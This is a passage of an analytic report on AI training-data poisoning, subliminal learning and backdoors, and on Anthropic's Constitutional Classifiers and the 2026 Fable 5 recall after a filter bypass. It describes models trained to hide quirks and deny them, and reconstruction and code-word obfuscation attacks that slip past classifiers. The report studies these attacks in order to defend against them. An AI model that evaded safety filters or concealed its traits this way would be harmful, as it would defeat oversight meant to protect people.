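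The main sceptical result is that subliminal learning seems to depend on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters fixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also failed to produce the effect in three models.

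Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. In one case, the student named wolves in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training, and in 13% with no instructions.

If this holds generally, companies that customise models with LoRA are at greater risk than a laboratory that trains all of a model's parameters on AI-written text. It is too early to rely on that, because some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, and van der Weijden and colleagues couldn't repeat them because OpenAI no longer offers the service for those models.

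It was also unclear whether anything more complicated than a favourite animal could pass this way, a limitation that Nature Asia's summary of the published study mentions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) offers evidence that it can. The team, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, took 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk and to deny it. One, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Students trained on these models' ordinary chat replies learned about the quirks, and removing every reply that displayed a quirk made no significant difference. The students could even describe one model's tendency to grow more excitable as a conversation went on, which a single reply can't show, although their training data contained only single replies. These experiments also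 used LoRA, and the effect was much weaker in a smaller student that didn't share the teacher's starting model.

The need for a shared starting model may not limit deliberate misuse. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack based on subliminal learning that works between different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data. This may not be quite the same effect as subliminal learning, since Gisler and colleagues note that in the *Phantom Transfer* team's earlier work, some associations with the trait remained in the text after filtering.

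### Changing how the student learns

A developer that can't clean the data can change the training instead. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty is strongest at the start of training and fades to zero. Across five small models learning to solve maths problems, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students' maths scores still rose by 22 points, compared with 23 under normal training, although one model gained 7 points less. Applying the penalty late in training, paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers all worked less well.

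Prasanna and colleagues found a simpler measure, which is to train on fewer distinct examples and repeat each one more often. With the total amount of training unchanged, this kept the gains in maths and passed on much less of the animal preference.

Other defences target one known trait. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) identify the direction in which the trait pushes the student and limit movement in that direction, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% (*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*). But such defences don't address the worrying case, a trait nobody suspects, and a developer who knew which trait to look for could simply test for it.

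Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They fine-tune copies of one model, each on a dataset from the same teacher but for a different task. The tasks change the parameters in different ways, while a hidden trait should push every copy in roughly the same direction. Their method averages the changes and gives less weight to directions in which the copies disagree. They can then amplify the remaining direction to see what the model starts to talk about, or subtract it. This recovered the hidden animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model without the researchers having to specify what to look for.

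The method always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, so a person still has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that the tasks themselves require. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty can be used without knowing the trait, contrary to Egan and colleagues' statement that all earlier defences require that knowledge. However, a developer who used it this way couldn't tell whether it had worked.

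### Checks that don't depend on reading the data

A filter that classifies text by its meaning can greatly reduce recognisably harmful text in a training set, but it cannot guarantee how a model trained on the rest will behave. A few missed documents may be enough to create a backdoor, and in subliminal learning the data may contain nothing the filter could recognise as harmful. Better filters will help much more against poisoned documents than against subliminal learning.

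Alternatively, developers can control where their data come from. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. For AI-written data, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced it and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Choosing a teacher from a different model family should also help, if Phantom Transfer turns out to be an exception. These measures are practical for data that a developer commissions or generates, but much harder to apply to billions of web pages.

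Developers can also test the trained model, which is easy for a known trait but hard for a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Standard benchmarks failed to distinguish Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored agents from clean ones. One type of scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a subtler backdoor, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with another, made that sample stand out.

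In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the model's weights without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. These backdoors were fine-tuned into models of a few hundred million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a large model poisoned from the start.

Subliminal learning can also be used to test a model for hidden behavior. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, the students picked up the teachers' quirks more readily than the habit of hiding them. When asked directly, the teachers disclosed their quirks in 22% of answers, while the students did so in 65% at the stage of training where disclosure peaked. A developer who distrusts a powerful model could therefore train a weaker one on its output and question the weaker one instead. The two models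 would have to share a starting point, and nobody has tried this on a model that began hiding something without being deliberately trained to.

Finally, a developer can monitor what the model does in use, without knowing how any harmful behaviour arose. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run. It caught every harmful action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the harmful action was the same each time, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor reliably detects that action in different settings.

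## Screening requests and answers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Developers cannot be sure what a model has learned in training, so companies that host models also screen conversations as they happen. The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic published the first version in January 2025 and, a year later, one that needs much less computing power.

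### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built their system from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which subjects the filter should block and which it should allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects was essential for keeping false positives down.

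A classifier also needs many labelled examples. The team used a version of Claude without safety training to write requests on every subject in the rules, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless conversations. The main advantage is that Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real conversations about it.

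The finished system has an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned language models. After each token Claude generates, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked.

Training a classifier to do this is awkward, because each example has a single label for the whole answer and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. If *p_t* is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens, the training score is

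(1 − *ω*) *p_t* + *ω* max(*p_1*, …, *p_t*)

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 during training. The maximum reflects real use, in which one high estimate ends the answer and nothing later can undo it. But with the maximum alone, only the highest-scoring token affects what the classifier learns, which can make training unstable. The team therefore starts with the direct estimate and brings in the maximum gradually.

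### Testing the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

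Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the grader required full detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all attempts. Many of the partial successes exploited the grader more than the filter. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

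The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable chatbot. It showed that a filter could withstand a large group of motivated attackers, but not that one would be practical for a company to use.

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted subjects, this time covering only chemical weapons. They tested these automatically on about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, a figure given in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. That increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

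These attacks didn't adapt to the filter, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of what a persistent person could do. Better evidence came from a public demonstration in February 2025, when anyone could spend a week trying to make a protected Claude model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which required typing in parts of the answer and making changes for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

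The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated accounts that kept triggering them. But a real attacker would have more than a week. The results suggest that the classifiers made universal jailbreaks rare and slow to find, but not impossible.

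Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that a filter that only slows attackers down can still matter for a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, since a jailbreak that works on one is likely to work on similar ones. An attacker can also look up some steps elsewhere.

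### What a filter misses when it reads one side

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts inside a longer text, and the model puts them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance with code words or metaphors.

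Both exploit the division of work between the classifiers. For example, a request might set up a code in which the names of foods stand for dangerous chemicals. The output classifier reads only the answer, which looks like cooking advice. The input classifier reads only the request, before the model has assembled its parts into anything recognisable. Each classifier could judge its own half correctly and still miss the harm in the conversation as a whole. Training either one on more examples has limited value, because the information needed to recognise the harm is in the other half.

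Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen this, and had trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up a code. But this made the output classifier depend on the input classifier. Once a request with a hidden code had got through, the output classifier had no way to interpret the answer. The two classifiers looked like separate layers, yet a failure of one could cause a failure of the other. (This applies only to some disguises. Many others are recognisable without the request, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.)

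### Reading both sides

The obvious remedy is to let one classifier read both the request and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time together with the request. The team used an ordinary input classifier for this, with no special training, and gave it the answer as well.

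To test the exchange classifier, Anthropic compared it with a new version of the 2025 design, paying red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, to try to break both. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

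The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, however, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Cascades

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade, like the two screens in the Deep Ignorance experiment, runs a classifier that needs little computing power on every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't block the user.

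In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as with the single exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

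In a cascade, a harmful conversation gets through if either the cheap classifier or the expensive one misses it, so the two don't work as two layers of defence. If the cheap classifier misses 2% of harmful conversations and the expensive one misses 3% of those it receives, about 4.9% get through. If both classifiers instead read everything, either could block a conversation, and their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 0.06%. A cascade saves money, but its users have to set the cheap classifier's threshold low enough to avoid losing much safety. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal tests.

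Google DeepMind uses a slightly different design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that needs little compute decides alone when its score is very high or very low. The cascade consults a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only for scores in between. It made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The lower error count implies that the classifier was at least as reliable as the language model on clear cases.

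### Probes on internal activations

The small classifier in Anthropic's cascade still accounted for about 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic. The next step was to replace it with something that used almost no compute.

When a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers pass on to one another. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers while the model is running. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

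*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights set in training, and *σ* is a function that converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work out for Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

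A single odd token can cause a naive probe to produce a high score. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that only a sustained signal counts. They also give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The probe can then give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer without penalty, but is heavily penalised for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

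In about 7,000 recorded red-teaming conversations, attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared how each ranked the recorded attacks by danger, and found that a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier greatly reduced the success of attacks, while averaging those of two language-model classifiers helped only a little. This is probably because two classifiers that process the same text in the same way miss similar attacks, whereas a probe uses the protected model's own processing of the text.

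Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because attackers have difficulty controlling a model's internal activations. But at Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. New designs largely fixed this, but unfamiliar jailbreaks and conversations with many turns remained difficult, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers. Their probes read only requests and covered only cyberattacks, so the results may not carry over to Anthropic's system. Still, they are a reason to think of probes mainly as a way to reduce the computation that screening requires.

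Probes have continued to improve. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) added a form of memory, so that each score reflects the conversation so far as well as the current token. They also labelled separate passages of each conversation as harmful or harmless, to train the probe to recognise where harm begins and ends. With both set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless records, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%.

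When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This estimate is probably too favourable. The attackers could not react to the probe, and the calculation counts an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the answer, when a user might already have read most of it.

### The combined system

Anthropic's 2026 system puts these parts together. A linear probe reads every conversation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. An exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads those conversations, and the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured each stage of the development in the same way:

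| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the combined system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

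The saving in compute is beyond doubt, but the gain in security is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the 2025 design and the combined system were equally easy to break, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two would still split at least this favourably for the combined system about 15% of the time. The test conditions also changed. For the cascade and the combined system, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria and paid more for universal attacks. These changes should have made the later systems easier to break, so the real improvement may be larger than the table shows.

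The combined system refuses 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the 2025 design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The combined system also refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced.

The finding that no universal jailbreak existed no longer holds for classifiers of this type in general. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It recommended that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

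A safeguard can fail even when its classifier recognises harm well. In the 2025 bug bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left those classifiers off for contractors' conversations for 11 months, a gap that red-teaming the classifier would not have revealed.

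### Who gets blocked by mistake

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests, which most users would never notice. But the refusals aren't spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If one request in a hundred concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on those, the filter would refuse 5% of them.

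The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because the developer then has more reason to block borderline requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it set the classifiers to block almost all questions about biology. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

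In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Students and patients benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Better rules can help the classifier distinguish questions about blood-test results from questions about weapons. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question, however, the rules can't tell them apart, so Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers separate access.

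### Do jailbreaks make a model less capable?

Defenders have also hoped that when a jailbreak gets past the filters, its disguise might confuse the model so much that the answers are of little use. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They applied each attack to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing gives 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions.

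Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had given this effect its name. It is hard to judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get the answers and marked them. They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

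The jailbreak tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack, and could differ greatly between attacks that got past refusals equally often. It was no smaller for larger models.

Newer models keep most of their capabilities when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, also from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five tests of biology and general science. They tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score. Claude Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning time allowed, lost 7.7%. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, still above the 83.3% that the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored without a jailbreak.

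Much of the difference comes from how well the models read disguised text. Haiku 4.5 often couldn't decode the question, so it couldn't answer it. Stronger models decoded more of the disguised questions and had enough capacity left to work on them. A disguise that stops one model from answering may therefore not stop its successor.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so an average over all of them doesn't show how much capability survives an attack that does. Some elaborate disguises evaded the deployed classifier in 52% to 92% of cases but lowered the models' scores by about a third. The strongest attack evaded it in 92% to 100% of cases and lowered scores by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues also found that making this attack better at evasion did not make the model's answers worse. A filter that forces attackers to use clumsy disguises therefore gives some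 extra protection, but that protection disappears once someone finds an attack that leaves the question readable.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder work. On a test of planning laboratory procedures for copying DNA, even Opus 4.6 fell from 97% to 73.2%. In a preliminary experiment with an AI agent that had to search for information, delegate tasks to other agents and write up a result, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on any such loss when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, because they adapted the jailbreaks to the agent themselves, and a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of its ability. The experiment also points to a difficulty for attackers, because an agent has to keep up the disguise through a long series of steps. Depending on the disguise, these agents left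 between about a quarter and three-quarters of their messages in plain text, where a filter could read them.

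## The recall of Claude Fable 5 after its filter was bypassed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model, after researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic soon accepted that the filter had failed but did not accept that the failure was dangerous.

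### Release, suspension and return

In April, Anthropic released a model called Mythos, at first to only 12 partner companies. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks by itself, and Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for the general public. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two versions of the same newer model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers that passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions.

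The safeguards were therefore the only difference between a mass-market product and a model that Anthropic would not sell to the public, which helps to explain why a bypass alarmed officials.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the bypass within days and reported it to the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models were a concern, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

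The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, then imposed export controls. No foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. This applied even inside the United States, because US rules treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

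Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the first talks ended without agreement. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the government ran its own tests, and CAISI and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

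### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models, and several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass.

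More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar case in an open letter, which The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises. They argued that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so, and that the controls took a valuable tool away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

If these findings are right, the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift. But the government was partly concerned about what the model could do if the filter failed more completely. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, because it would not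 surpass that bar even without its filter, whereas Fable 5 without its filter is roughly Mythos 5.

Anthropic's comparison can't fully resolve that concern, because it tested only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not the most their technique could obtain. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities specific to Mythos. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is compatible with the official's account, since a strong filter can still have a flaw that needs fixing, but the public heard each side's version from people with a stake in it.

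Much of the government's anger was about Anthropic's conduct. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government oversight of new models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the body that could have reviewed it existed. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said the company had failed to "honor" the order. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. A source close to the company disputed claims that its executives had been hard to reach, saying they were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

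Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The recall is poor evidence of how dangerous the bypass was, because a company on better terms with the government might have received only a phone call and a deadline for a repair.

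### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter would block new techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

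This added to a filter that was strict by design. In early July Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses include developing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but an attacker would do the same things, so Fable 5 should block these too until Anthropic can verify who is asking.
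- Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders. An example is finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass, although some get blocked by mistake.

The "safety margin" is the harmless or probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks to be more certain of catching harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

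An invented example shows the drawback. Suppose a classifier gives every security-related request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and it blocks any that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 10,000 |
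|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 228 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1,587 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks about 100 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops, and lowering it from 1 to 0 blocks about 1,600 more for each. These harmless requests come mostly from programmers and security staff.

The margin is more useful against jailbreaks than these figures suggest. If a disguise lowers the score of every harmful request by 1, a filter with its threshold at 1 misses 16 harmful requests in 100, up from 2.3. Widening the margin by moving the threshold to 0 brings the misses back down to 2.3. But a disguise that lowered the scores by 3 would give harmful requests the same scores as harmless ones, and no threshold could separate them.

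A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. If retraining moved the average harmful score from 3 to 4, a threshold of 2 would miss 2.3 harmful requests and block 228 harmless ones. The old classifier with a threshold of 1 would miss as many harmful requests but block seven times as many harmless ones. Anthropic attempted this kind of improvement when it retrained its biology classifier in August. The June repair, which had to be ready in under three weeks, reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

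Anthropic also uses the safety margin to classify jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak reaches only requests in that margin, or sometimes slightly into ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, and nobody had found a universal one by then.

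Amazon's exploit demonstration doesn't fit this scheme well, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic can fairly reply that a demonstration Haiku 4.5 could write isn't very dangerous. But a company that sets the margin can also decide that a given failure fell within it, which is one reason to want a standard that others have agreed to.

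### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. The uncertainty also affected other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while the company held daily technical discussions about its release.

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

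| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

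The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, or if no repair is likely soon. Without this option, adding the scores could make a very dangerous technique look moderate merely because it was secret and hard to use.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious, but a jailbreak that finds it today adds no capability because every security scanner already detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two other examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack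 is rated CJS-4, and getting a model to produce a standard tutorial example of a database attack is rated CJS-0.

Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools makes sense for a company deciding what to repair first. But that baseline rises as models improve. If every leading model became able to do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocked the ability in any one of them would score zero for capability gain, even though the world would be less safe than before.

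The scale also reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends with a rating of CJS-0. Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the Fable 5 bypass would presumably get that rating. Officials were concerned about what else the technique might unlock, which the scale covers under breadth. Assessors would never reach breadth unless they used their discretion to raise the level. A government using the scale might reasonably want breadth tested first.

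### Could any filter be impossible to bypass?

During the dispute, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that people can jailbreak every current model and that there is no known technical fix. Anthropic took the same position, having warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive and to catch the successful ones through monitoring, so it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The government eventually accepted a repair that blocks one technique almost all the time.

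The experts' doubts rest mainly on experience, including AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical argument by proving that, under certain assumptions, there are models for which no efficient prompt filter can work.

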